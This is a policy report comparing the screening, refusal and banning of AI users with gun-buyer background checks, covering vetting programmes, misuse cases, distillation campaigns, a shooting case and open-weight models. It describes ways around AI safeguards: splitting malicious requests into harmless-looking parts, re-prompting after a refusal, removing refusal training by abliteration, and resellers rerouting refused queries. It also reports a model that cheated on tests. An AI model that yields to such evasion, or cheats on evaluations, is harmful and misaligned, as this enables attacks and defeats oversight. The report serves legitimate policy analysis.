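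Applicants whom AI services refuse have few rights. Anthropic aims to decide Defense applications in two days and Red Team applications in two weeks, and anyone it refuses can reapply after seven days. OpenAI lets some people repeat the verification, but its support staff cannot override a decision or give details of the checks behind it. A refused gun buyer, by contrast, has a right to know the reason.

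Mistaken approvals are easier to undo for AI services than for guns, because a company can close an account in moments, whereas ATF agents have to go and recover a gun. When OpenAI found a fault in its verification process, it removed access from the affected Daybreak Blue accounts, apologised, and told the users to reapply, with no guarantee of success. But removing access doesn't recover any attack code that a user has already obtained.

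Google has used the same approach on a smaller scale. In April 2025 it announced an experimental security model, Sec-Gemini, and offered it to selected organisations and professionals who applied. Google also sells Claude through its cloud service, but those customers must apply to Anthropic for the vetted tiers.

### Vetted access for biology

Biologists face tighter restrictions, and OpenAI's programmes for them are not open to individuals without an institution. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* offers vetted organisations access to its general models for life-science work. The applicant's research purpose must fit the institution's mission. Under the terms, the organisation must report any suspected misuse within 24 hours and name a person to watch for insider threats. OpenAI can suspend access at its sole discretion.

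Customers must apply separately to use GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's most capable biology models. The Discovery tier is for everyday tasks such as analysing data and planning experiments. The Research tier has the stronger models and requires a further review. Businesses with a suitable contract can apply, as can laboratories at American universities, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*.

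Anthropic has moved more slowly. In August 2026, its *Expanding support for scientists* said that Fable models would continue to block professional biology and drug-development queries, which left researchers in biology and chemistry with Opus models. Anthropic was developing an access programme with the US government and had enrolled the first participants. It has also retrained its classifier, the software that decides which requests to block, so fewer scientists need vetting. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* reports that the new version allows a wider range of harmless work while still generally catching dangerous requests.

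Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has screened biologists who want to run its AlphaFold 3 model themselves. The model predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules. In November 2024 DeepMind began giving the model's parameters, at its sole discretion, to academics who applied. It could not monitor what recipients did with them.

### What a list of prohibited AI users would need

A government that wanted a Brady check for AI would first have to define who is prohibited. Most categories of prohibited gun buyers rest on a decision that a court or another authority has already made, such as a felony conviction. Few people have convictions for hacking, and hardly any for biological weapons offences, so a list limited to those crimes would miss almost everyone who might misuse AI. Adding all felons would bar millions of people with no interest in hacking or biological weapons, many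 of whom need AI for their jobs.

The list would also need a source of records. American courts could supply convictions, but AI companies have customers all over the world, most of whom the FBI's criminal histories would not cover. The companies' own records of banned users are more relevant. However, a ban reflects one company's view that someone broke its rules, and the company may know that person only by an email address and a payment card unless it verified their identity. Checking customers against any such list would require all of them to prove who they are, including the great majority who now don't have to.

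Some agency would have to run the system and correct its errors. The FBI has the experience, and the Commerce Department already administers export controls, but neither has a mandate to decide who may use a chatbot. Searches by name already match some gun buyers to other people's records, and names from a hundred countries in several alphabets would produce more false matches. Anyone on the list would need to be told why and be able to appeal the entry to someone outside the company that reported them.

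The closest American precedent is the screening of people who handle dangerous pathogens and toxins. Federal law bars "restricted persons" from handling them, and the definition includes many of the same groups as the gun law, such as felons, fugitives, unlawful drug users and people committed to a mental institution. Laboratories must register, the Justice Department vets each person, and the laboratory controls access from day to day. This is practical for a small number of laboratory workers whose employers know them, but it would be much harder for everyone with an AI account.

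### Proposals and laws

Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, would screen users of AI tools that design proteins and genomes much as banks screen customers to prevent money laundering, by verifying who they are and then monitoring what they do. They argue that nobody can reliably predict from a new protein's sequence whether it is dangerous, so companies should put more weight on who is asking. Their scheme has three tiers:

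1. A research institution vouches for the scientist's identity and purpose, and the company that hosts the model decides which institutions to trust.
2. Software compares the model's outputs with known pathogens and sends suspicious ones to a human reviewer.
3. The company watches each user's activity over time for patterns that don't fit the stated research.

The tiers depend on each other. A scientist developing an influenza vaccine might generate sequences that resemble a virus, and a reviewer who knew her purpose would let her continue. If someone who had said he was studying mitochondria generated the same sequences, the reviewer would look more closely.

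Feldman and colleagues would also refuse anyone on existing government lists, including sanctioned people, foreign terrorist organisations and people convicted under biological weapons laws. When one company revoked a user's access for misuse, it would add that user to a registry shared with the other companies, so that he could not move to a competitor. The registry is the closest thing in the proposal to a prohibited-user list, and it most needs safeguards because the other companies would repeat any mistake one company made. The proposal requires human review before anyone loses access, but lets each company design its own appeals process.

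They acknowledge that the scheme cannot control models that people download and run themselves, and that a hostile state could set up a front institution. A scientist with a real post and bad intentions would also pass the first tier. Still, most biological designs are useless without a laboratory to make and test them, so asking for an institution's backing imposes less on users here than it would for software.

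Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed in 2023 to screen customers at an earlier stage. Training a powerful model takes enormous computing power, which many developers rent from cloud companies. Under their plan, the US government would require those companies to verify customers who rent more than a set amount, keep records and report high-risk ones. Ordinary customers would fall below the threshold. A provider can also cut off rented computing at any time, whereas an exporter cannot take back a chip it has sold. The plan targets people who build dangerous models, so it would not stop someone from misusing an existing one through a cheap subscription.

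In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report those training powerful AI models. A year later the rule was still a proposal, and President Trump had revoked the executive order that its reporting requirement was based on. The federal government has shown more interest in screening by companies that make synthetic DNA. A 2024 federal framework covers screening orders and verifying customers, and Feldman and colleagues note that the Trump administration's AI plan called for mandatory screening.

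Neither the United States nor the European Union appears to require AI companies in general to identify their users. The EU's AI Act makes developers of the most capable models assess and reduce serious risks, and the accompanying code of practice mentions limiting access to vetted users as one way to do so. Since January 2023, China has required services that generate or alter text, images, audio or video to verify users' real identities before letting them publish.

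### Privacy, exclusion and power

Identity checks create a store of passport and face images that thieves and governments may want. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* describes users' worries about what would happen to their data. Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* reports that Anthropic's privacy policy of July 2026 lists facial geometry among the data the company may collect. Some jurisdictions give such data special legal protection. Anthropic says it collects the minimum, uses it only to confirm identity and meet its legal and safety obligations, never trains models on it, and leaves the images with Persona.

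That addresses the fear of commercial use well, but it does less about a leak or a government demand. Customers' conversations may also reveal more than their passports do, and Anthropic normally requires members of its cybersecurity programme to let it retain their conversations to check for misuse. Gun buyers are better protected because the FBI must destroy approved buyers' records within a day. A similar legal limit on how long AI companies may keep identity documents would be a small burden on them, but they would find it harder to stop retaining conversations because monitoring depends on them.

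Screening also shuts out people with good reasons for access. Both companies reject digital identity cards and photocopies, so someone without a physical document cannot pass. Independent security researchers can apply for Defense Access and Daybreak Blue, but not for the highest tiers. In an October 2026 version of its programme page, Anthropic said that it also considers whether an organisation's government could compel access, and that it is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or police.

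One security researcher wrote in a forum post, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, that Anthropic had approved him at once, while OpenAI refused his personal application even though he had passed its identity check. Support staff told him they could do nothing. This is one person's account, but it fits OpenAI's description of how refusals work. OpenAI concedes in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims.

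The companies mainly reply that refused applicants can still use the ordinary models, which can review code and fix known flaws. Feldman and colleagues add that universities could sponsor independent scientists. Both points are fair, but the ordinary models are least useful for the work that led someone to apply, and sponsorship favours people who already have connections. Publishing a reason for each refusal and letting applicants appeal to a person would help more, though the reasons would have to be general enough that impostors couldn't learn from them how to pass.

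Vetted access also gives a few companies, and the US government, a say in who can defend themselves with the best tools. The government's role is growing. According to Sobhan (2026), *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners while it was restricting Anthropic's models in June 2026. A bank in a country that the US government distrusts may be unable to get these tools while facing attackers with equally good AI.

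Defenders of these programmes can answer that somebody has to decide who gets attack tools, because the alternatives are to give them to everyone or to nobody. Competition also limits each company's power, since the researcher whom OpenAI turned away could still use Claude. That protection would disappear if the companies shared a registry of refused users, which is a strong reason to require an independent appeal before they create the registry.

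## What happens when AI services refuse or ban users

Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). It received 52,000 appeals in those months, about one for every 28 bans, and overturned 1,700 bans, so about 3 per cent of the appeals succeeded. Refused gun buyers appeal about one denial in five and win about a quarter of those appeals.

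This doesn't show that Anthropic's bans are more accurate. A gun buyer whose record is wrong will fail the check at every shop until the FBI corrects it, so he has good reason to appeal. Someone wrongly banned from Claude has less reason to, because they can sign up with a competitor in minutes. Many of the banned accounts probably also belonged to people who open them in bulk and expect to lose them. The total number of bans is a poor measure of misuse because it includes people banned only for living in a country Anthropic doesn't serve.

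OpenAI's threat reports count networks of accounts instead. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says the company had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024.

### Twelve cases

The table below describes twelve cases of misuse. Most come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The others come from OpenAI's 2025 report, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), and a letter to the Canadian government from OpenAI's vice-president of global policy (O'Leary, 2026). An API key is a code that lets software use a customer's account, and a VPN is a service that can hide a user's location. The entries in the third column are inferences from the published facts.

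| Who they were | How they got access | On a list, or barred by a rule, beforehand? | What exposed them | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Chinese AI companies copying Claude's abilities | Resellers with fraudulent accounts | Barred by Anthropic's rules on China | Patterns across many accounts | Anthropic |
| Three Iranian state propaganda bodies | VPNs and foreign phone numbers | Barred by country | Internal investigation | Anthropic |
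| Virologists seeking to enhance the chikungunya virus | A reseller using American servers | Barred by country | Software that screens biology requests | Anthropic |
| A French-speaking hacker attacking European political parties | Stolen API keys | None known | Not disclosed | Anthropic |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group | Their own accounts, then victims' API keys | None known | Not disclosed | Anthropic |
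| A Bangladeshi producing fake political news | 29 accounts in rotation | None known | Internal investigation | Anthropic |
| A consultant building a surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service | His own subscription | None known | Not disclosed | Anthropic |
| A Russian speaker producing propaganda for a Central African radio station | One account | Possibly, through links to the sanctioned Wagner Group | Tip from the research project All Eyes on Wagner | Anthropic |
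| A Kenyan writing fake grassroots posts | One account | Possibly in OpenAI's records of banned users | Tip from OpenAI | Anthropic |
| A Chinese-language phishing group | Several accounts | One email address reportedly used for phishing | Not disclosed | OpenAI |
| "Stop News", a Russian propaganda operation | New accounts after an earlier ban | In OpenAI's own records | Not disclosed | OpenAI |
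| The attacker in the Tumbler Ridge shooting | Her own account, and a second one | None known | Automated detection, then human review | O’Leary |

Nothing in these accounts suggests that any of the twelve would have appeared on a list of people with criminal convictions. Five were on no known list. The Chinese companies, the Iranian bodies and the virologists were barred because of their location or ownership, and all three groups disguised themselves or gained access through someone else. A check at sign-up would therefore have passed most of the people no rule covered, and those who were barred had already prepared for such a check.

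The AI companies' own records were the most likely to have helped. OpenAI had banned Stop News before, and OpenAI's tip about repeat offenders led Anthropic to the Kenyan operator. Of the cases in the table, these two best support the shared registry that Feldman and colleagues propose, although an informal tip was enough in the Kenyan case.

When AI companies disclose how they caught a user, it was usually through the user's behaviour on the service or a tip from outside. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes an investigation that began with a lead from Meta, and its *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes another that began with a lead from WhatsApp. Social media companies see the fake posts and scam messages that an AI company's customers send, which the AI company usually can't see.

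The table has a strong bias because companies can publish only the cases they detect. It omits people who misused a model without being noticed, which makes monitoring look more effective than it is, and people who gave up when a service asked for a passport, which makes identity checks look less effective than they are. The surveys of armed prisoners had the same weakness. Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones. The table's cases were chosen from these for variety, so its proportions do not reflect actual rates.

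Outsiders can rarely check who was behind an account, and the companies have interests of their own. Anthropic, for instance, campaigns for export controls on China and loses business when Chinese companies copy its models.

The fact that a user is barred from a service is also weak evidence that they are dangerous. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic was entitled to ban those researchers, but most of the bans would have prevented no harm.

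### 24,000 fraudulent accounts

The three Chinese companies in the table are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Anthropic accuses them of using Claude for distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. AI companies routinely distill their own models. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that the three companies had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

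Most of the requests would have looked innocent on their own. In a typical prompt, the user asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. The campaigns stood out because variations of the same prompt arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts. Anthropic used network addresses, technical data and, in some cases, information from other companies to identify who was responsible. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers.

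Closing accounts one by one achieved little because the resellers replaced them. One reseller's network had more than 20,000 accounts running at once and mixed the AI companies' requests with those of unrelated customers. The figure of 24,000 therefore reflects the resellers' methods more than the number of misusers, who worked for three companies. Gun denial counts also include some people more than once, but the overcounting can be thousands of times larger when accounts are easy to open.

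The companies returned after the bans. In September Anthropic reported new campaigns by all three and by four other Chinese developers. It counted more than 23 million exchanges by Moonshot between May and July, and 12.1 million by DeepSeek in two weeks of July. Better detection may explain part of the increase. Alibaba ran the largest campaign, with over 151 million exchanges in three months. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the company quickly moved its traffic to a second pool of accounts.

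These are one company's accusations against its competitors. TechInformed noted in February that none of the three had responded publicly. According to Just Security, OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a US House committee. That complaint provides some corroboration, though OpenAI also competes with DeepSeek.

Anthropic responded partly with more screening. In February it tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it called the routes that fraudsters exploited most. Impostors could exploit the vetted programmes for security testers and biologists in the same way. Anthropic can now also demand proof of identity from accounts that show signs of resale or of use in a barred country. It bans accounts that fail this check but has not said how many do.

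### Stolen access

A reseller resembles a straw buyer, while a stolen API key is more like a stolen gun. The key's rightful owner passed whatever check there was, and screening the owner more strictly would not have prevented the theft.

The French-speaking hacker in the table ran his campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys. He targeted 42 organisations and got inside at least 14 of them. One of the extortion group's affiliates used a single victim's key for about three weeks to attack other targets. A stolen key gives the thief free computing and helps hide his activity, which appears under the owner's name and blends in with the owner's own. The owner can cancel a stolen key as soon as he notices the theft, which he couldn't do with a stolen gun.

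Criminals have also found ways around identity checks. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking group that collected verified accounts at online exchanges and marketplaces, and took over sessions from people who had verified their real identities. The group also sought access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. It attacked about thirty AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen routes to the model, all of which failed. This is only one case, but it suggests that a model available to very few people is much harder to reach than one on general sale.

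Misuse of Anthropic's best-protected models also seems to have been rare. Apart from one distillation campaign, none of the cases in the September report involved Claude Fable or the Mythos models. Their safeguards may be the reason, but Fable was also new, so people had had less time to misuse it, and the general public could not use Mythos.

### Trying again, switching and giving up

No company appears to have published the share of banned users who come back, so the share *s* of blocked people who find another source is as uncertain for AI services as for guns. The evidence consists of individual cases.

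Several users came back to the service that had banned them. OpenAI exposed Stop News in October 2024 and reported a year later that it had banned more of the operation's accounts. The reseller that served the virologists regained access to Claude within days of Anthropic's ban in May 2026, and within weeks was using new subscriptions under new identities. OpenAI says scam centres very often try to restart after a disruption, changing some of their methods to avoid being caught again.

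Others went to a competitor. In 2024, OpenAI banned an influence operation it called "A2Z", and Anthropic later found an operation on its own service that OpenAI linked to the same actor. The virologists' reseller adapted its platform to send biology requests automatically to another company's more permissive model when Claude would refuse them.

These cases can't establish that most banned users return, because investigators don't see the users who give up or who return undetected. Companies could estimate the return rate by counting how many users whose identities they had verified before banning them reappeared with the same documents, payment details or devices. That count would still miss users who had switched to a competitor, unless the companies compared records.

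Refusing a single request affects the user less than a ban does, and the results are mixed. An Iranian developing malware made ten openly malicious requests, and Claude refused nine. The safeguards worked less well when he split the work into parts that looked harmless. In another case, Claude declined to write a report for Chinese security officials on suppressing dissent, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for control. Unlike these users, a gun buyer who is refused can't change the answer by asking the same dealer differently.

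Refusals sometimes pushed people towards less useful help. A researcher working to make bird flu better adapted to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, but the biology safeguards confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic judged that their help was mostly clerical work and basic study design. Zhipu, another Chinese developer, gave up trying to extract hacking skills from Fable and switched to an older Claude model and a competitor's leading one, because its staff thought the safeguards there were weaker. Both users carried on, so displacement was complete in that sense, but the researcher at least ended up with a worse tool.

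In one case a refusal seems to have changed very little. A ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user later asked ChatGPT to edit reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. OpenAI could not tell whether the refusal had made the campaign slower or cruder.

A ban can also come too late. By the time Anthropic banned the consultant in Mali, Claude had helped him build a system to monitor about 25 million SIM cards. The ban ended his design work, but the system ran on the intelligence service's premises with a local model, and Anthropic acknowledges that it could do nothing about that.

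### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that about 25 others were injured. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025.

O'Leary's letter gives OpenAI's version. An automated system flagged the account and passed it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether she had broken the rules on violence and whether to tell the police. They banned her but did not contact the police, because they saw no "credible and imminent planning", the company's threshold for doing so. Fortune (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that about a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities.

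OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police only after the shooting, the force confirmed in the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026). The provincial government says OpenAI staff did not mention the account at a previously scheduled meeting with its officials the day after the attack.

The ban had not kept her off ChatGPT either. OpenAI has a system for recognising banned users who open new accounts, but it missed her. The company found her second account only after police had released her name, and then passed the account to investigators. paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) describes this as getting around the ban. O'Leary does not say when she opened the account or what she used it for, so it is unclear whether the account could have given a second warning.

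If she did move to the second account after June, the ban may have left OpenAI knowing less about her. It had connected the first account with violence and could have kept watching it, but it did not recognise the second as hers. Letting a dangerous user stay so that the company can watch them is risky too, but a company that bans a user without reporting them to anyone can no longer watch them, and they are still free to act.

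OpenAI had already loosened its criteria for reporting users to the police in the months before the letter, with advice from specialists in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. The new rules account for the possibility that someone planning violence will never mention the target, the means and the timing in a conversation. O'Leary says OpenAI would report the June account if it found it today. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular reviews of the thresholds in the automated system.

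Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town in April. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient". In February, Eby had argued for a national threshold for when AI companies must report a user. The case for such a threshold is strong, since a private company otherwise decides alone, and without consequences, which threats to report to the police.

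The right threshold for reporting users to police is much harder to determine. OpenAI has argued that reporting too readily also does harm, because a police visit can distress someone who meant nothing by what they wrote. Suppose, hypothetically, that a company bans 20,000 accounts a year for violent content, and 20 of the owners would go on to attack somebody. If it reports all of them, police receive 999 false alarms for every real one. If a stricter rule picks out 200 accounts that include five of the attackers, police receive 39 false alarms for every real one, but the other 15 attackers go unreported. Nobody has published the true figures, and without them nobody can show that either OpenAI's old threshold or its new one is right.

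The FBI does not have to make this judgement when it refuses a gun buyer, because it must report every denial to local police. The police then have at least a name and a legal reason for the denial. A report from an AI company would give police no legal reason for the ban, and perhaps no name if the company never verified the user. Even a prompt report might not have prevented the shooting in Tumbler Ridge. That would have depended on what police could lawfully have done, eight months before the attack, about someone who had not yet committed a provable crime.

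## AI that can be used without any screening

People whom AI services refuse or ban can download an open-weight model and use it without an account. Developers of closed models keep the parameters private, so they can screen their users. In early December 2026, the best open-weight model was about as capable as the best closed model on public sale three months earlier. In hacking, open-weight models are six to seven months behind closed ones, according to the latest estimate.

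### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

Every request to a closed model passes through computers that the developer or a partner controls, so the developer can check who is asking, block the request or ban the user. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, or weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy where nobody else sees the requests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, points out that the developer loses those controls permanently, because people can download the files and pass them on. ATF agents can at least try to collect a gun that a dealer should not have sold, but a published model may have thousands of copies.

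Websites that distribute models can delete them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, but it doesn't affect copies people already have.

Developers train most open-weight models to refuse some requests. That training is stored in the weights, so anyone who has them can alter it by training the model further or by "abliteration", which suppresses the internal activity that produces refusals. AISI describes refusal training as often easy to reverse, but its testers seldom needed to reverse it. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, they asked again.

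The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested a model from Zhipu, known outside China as Z.ai, for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused ten technical tasks that involved building an exploit (code that uses a software flaw to attack) with no malicious purpose stated.

Zhipu was more careful with the next version, GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company held back the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model, then published them for anyone to use. This gave a few defenders a short head start. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, can continue vetting users of their strongest hacking models for as long as they keep the weights private.

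### The gap in months

Researchers measure the gap in time by finding the first closed model that matched an open-weight model's score and counting the days between the two releases. The research organisation Epoch AI has done this repeatedly and collects the results in *Open-weight models*. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a different index and has the most recent figure. The gaps in the table's CAISI rows come from the release dates of the models CAISI judged similar.

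| Field | When | Measured by | Open-weight model | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | October 2025 | Epoch AI | Average of the leaders | 3 |
| Overall | January–May 2026 | Epoch AI | Average of the leaders | 4 |
| Overall | June 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | 6 |
| Overall | December 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 |
| Hacking | January–September 2025 | AISI | Leading models | 6–10 |
| Hacking | June 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2 | 4–7 |
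| Hacking | June 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| Hacking | October 2026 | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |

The overall gap shows no clear trend during 2026. AISI found that the gap in hacking narrowed between 2025 and mid-2026. Epoch AI's October figure is higher, but it comes from different tests, so it is weak evidence that the gap widened again.

The gap also grows every day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. An American ban on publishing weights would therefore have left the best open-weight model available. Washington debated such a ban in summer 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

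Most of these figures may make open-weight models look better than they are, because developers can train on public test questions or tune their models to them. *How far behind are open models* compared scores on 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. CAISI's results fit this pattern. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91 per cent, the same as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. On a private test of translating programs into other programming languages, it scored 42 per cent, compared with 61 per cent for Opus. Training on or tuning to the public questions may not fully explain the difference, since most leading models now score so highly on GPQA that the test barely distinguishes between them.

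Mozilla, which champions open AI, has an estimate more favourable to open models, based on the length of task a model can complete. Closed models were 4.4 months ahead in September, but the length of task that open-weight models could handle was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, the gap would disappear in about eleven months. The overall scores show no sign of converging that quickly.

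### Hacking

ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 real flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript and scores how far the model gets towards a full exploit. The British and American institutes used it in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July, scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. Kimi K3 never ran code of the attacker's choice on the target, which is the most serious outcome. The most capable closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

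The institutes also had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The attack had 32 steps, which they estimate would take a human expert 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, while the two most reliable closed models finished it in six and seven. The network was an easy target because there were no defenders, no security software and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the model started with access to it.

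GLM-5.3, launched in August, appears to have closed much of this gap. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compares its ability to build exploits with that of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected defenders in April. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, gives the counts as 50 exploits in 410 attempts for GLM-5.3 and 56 for Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu and has an interest in making unscreened models look dangerous. But Epoch AI, which has no such stake, found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers publish the code of a fix before users receive the update, so an attacker has time to work out the flaw and use it.

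*SoK* (2026), a review of AI in vulnerability research, dates capabilities by their first demonstration. By that method, open-weight models could find and confirm software flaws at a high level within 10 to 14 months of the first system to do so. The review treats these delays as upper limits because a model may have had the ability before anyone demonstrated it. It also notes that benchmarks suggest a gap of about eight months.

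In all these comparisons, CAISI and AISI tested the American models with their main safeguards turned off, to measure the most the models could do. A customer who hasn't passed the vetting gets the same models with safeguards on, and the safeguards may block a hacking request. For that customer, an open-weight model that is six months behind may already be the better hacking tool.

### Biology

No estimate in months seems to exist for biology. The most direct comparison dates from August 2025, when OpenAI tested its open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, before releasing it. The test covered troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, the know-how that scientists pick up in the laboratory and seldom write down. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model. Open-weight models from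 DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well, and the top scores were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

The difference was only 1.2 points, but so many models scored close together that the test may not have distinguished good ones from very good ones. The result is also more than a year old, and closed models have improved a great deal since.

CAISI found in July 2026 that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models tested. CAISI graded whether the model answered and how fully, but did not check whether the answers were correct. The finding is therefore about the model's safeguards, and a detailed answer could still have been useless in a laboratory.

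### Who uses these models for harm

Anthropic and OpenAI can count the accounts they ban, but when someone runs a model on their own computer, no company sees how they use it. Investigators may learn of misuse if they seize the computer, the user talks, or the user also has an account with a screened service. Anthropic knew about the surveillance system in Mali, which ran on a local model, because the consultant had designed it with Claude. A misuser doesn't need to own the hardware, because someone else can run a permissive model and sell access to it, much as the virologists' reseller sold access to another company's model.

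Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, looked for serious attacks publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 and found none by 6 October 2026, more than a month after its weights came out, as Blanco reports. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open-weight models. The lack of reported attacks counts against predictions of immediate disaster, but a month is a short time to detect an attack, investigate it and publish the results. Investigators also may not be able to tell which model wrote the code left on a victim's computer.

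Refusals also push legitimate users towards unscreened models. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) reports that Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, asked commercial AI services to analyse material from a live attack. The services refused, so Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers.

### What still holds misusers back

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* separates three quantities: the time between two releases, the time a misuser needs to switch, and the time until someone carries out an attack. A hacker who already runs GLM-5.3 can switch in minutes, while someone who has only used a chatbot on a phone may never manage it.

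Hardware is the most obvious obstacle. CAISI ran the previous version of GLM-5.3 on data-centre chips, at one byte per parameter. In that format, GLM-5.3's 320 billion parameters take up 320 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer's graphics card holds. A misuser can rent data-centre chips or pay a company that hosts the model, but either normally means opening an account, and the provider could then screen them. Smaller models avoid this problem but perform somewhat worse. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models able to run on a consumer graphics card catch up with the best AI systems within a year.

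The price of running the models is a weak barrier. AISI estimated that one long attempt at a simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 with the older Claude models that performed similarly. These estimates use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open-weight models elsewhere, so actual costs may differ.

Open-weight models are also less reliable, especially on long tasks. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.2 often completed the early stages of an attack but solved none of the challenges in one set of long tasks. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 did better but had no confirmed successes on a harder set. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 carried out some multistage attacks in Irregular's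 tests but also broke instructions and cheated.

An attacker can partly make up for this by trying again, since ten attempts at $46 each cost only $460. Against a real company, though, each failure may alert the defenders. The attacker also needs enough skill to get into the network and to notice when the model has gone wrong.

### Age checks on adult websites

Nobody appears to have measured how many people refused by an AI service switch to an open-weight model. The closest evidence comes from online age checks. In January 2023, Louisiana began requiring websites with substantial adult content to verify visitors' ages through a government identity document or a commercial service. Other states followed, and many people had to choose between proving their age, going elsewhere and giving up.

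Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, studied Louisiana and 17 other states using Google Trends, which shows how popular a search term is by place and week. They compared each state with a synthetic control, as in the studies of gun permits. To avoid picking the most striking result, they registered their plan in advance and repeated the analysis under many reasonable choices of method.

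*Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* reports that three months after age-verification laws passed, searches for the largest site that complied had fallen by 51 per cent, while searches for the largest site that did not comply had risen by 48.1 per cent. Searches for VPNs, which hide a visitor's location, also rose.

The first two figures are percentages of different totals, so they don't show how many of the lost searches moved to the other site. If the complying site had 100 searches a week and the other site had 40, the complying site would lose 51 and the other would gain 19, so most of the lost searches would not have moved there. If both sites had started with 100, nearly all of the lost searches could have moved there.

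Searches are also a poor measure of use. A regular visitor may type the address or use a bookmark and never appear in the data. One search for a VPN can lead to years of hidden visits, and once the VPN is on, Google may attribute later searches to a different state, which would look like a fall in demand in the person's own state. News coverage of a law can also make people search for a site they never visit. The laws aim to protect children, but Google Trends doesn't separate children's searches from adults'.

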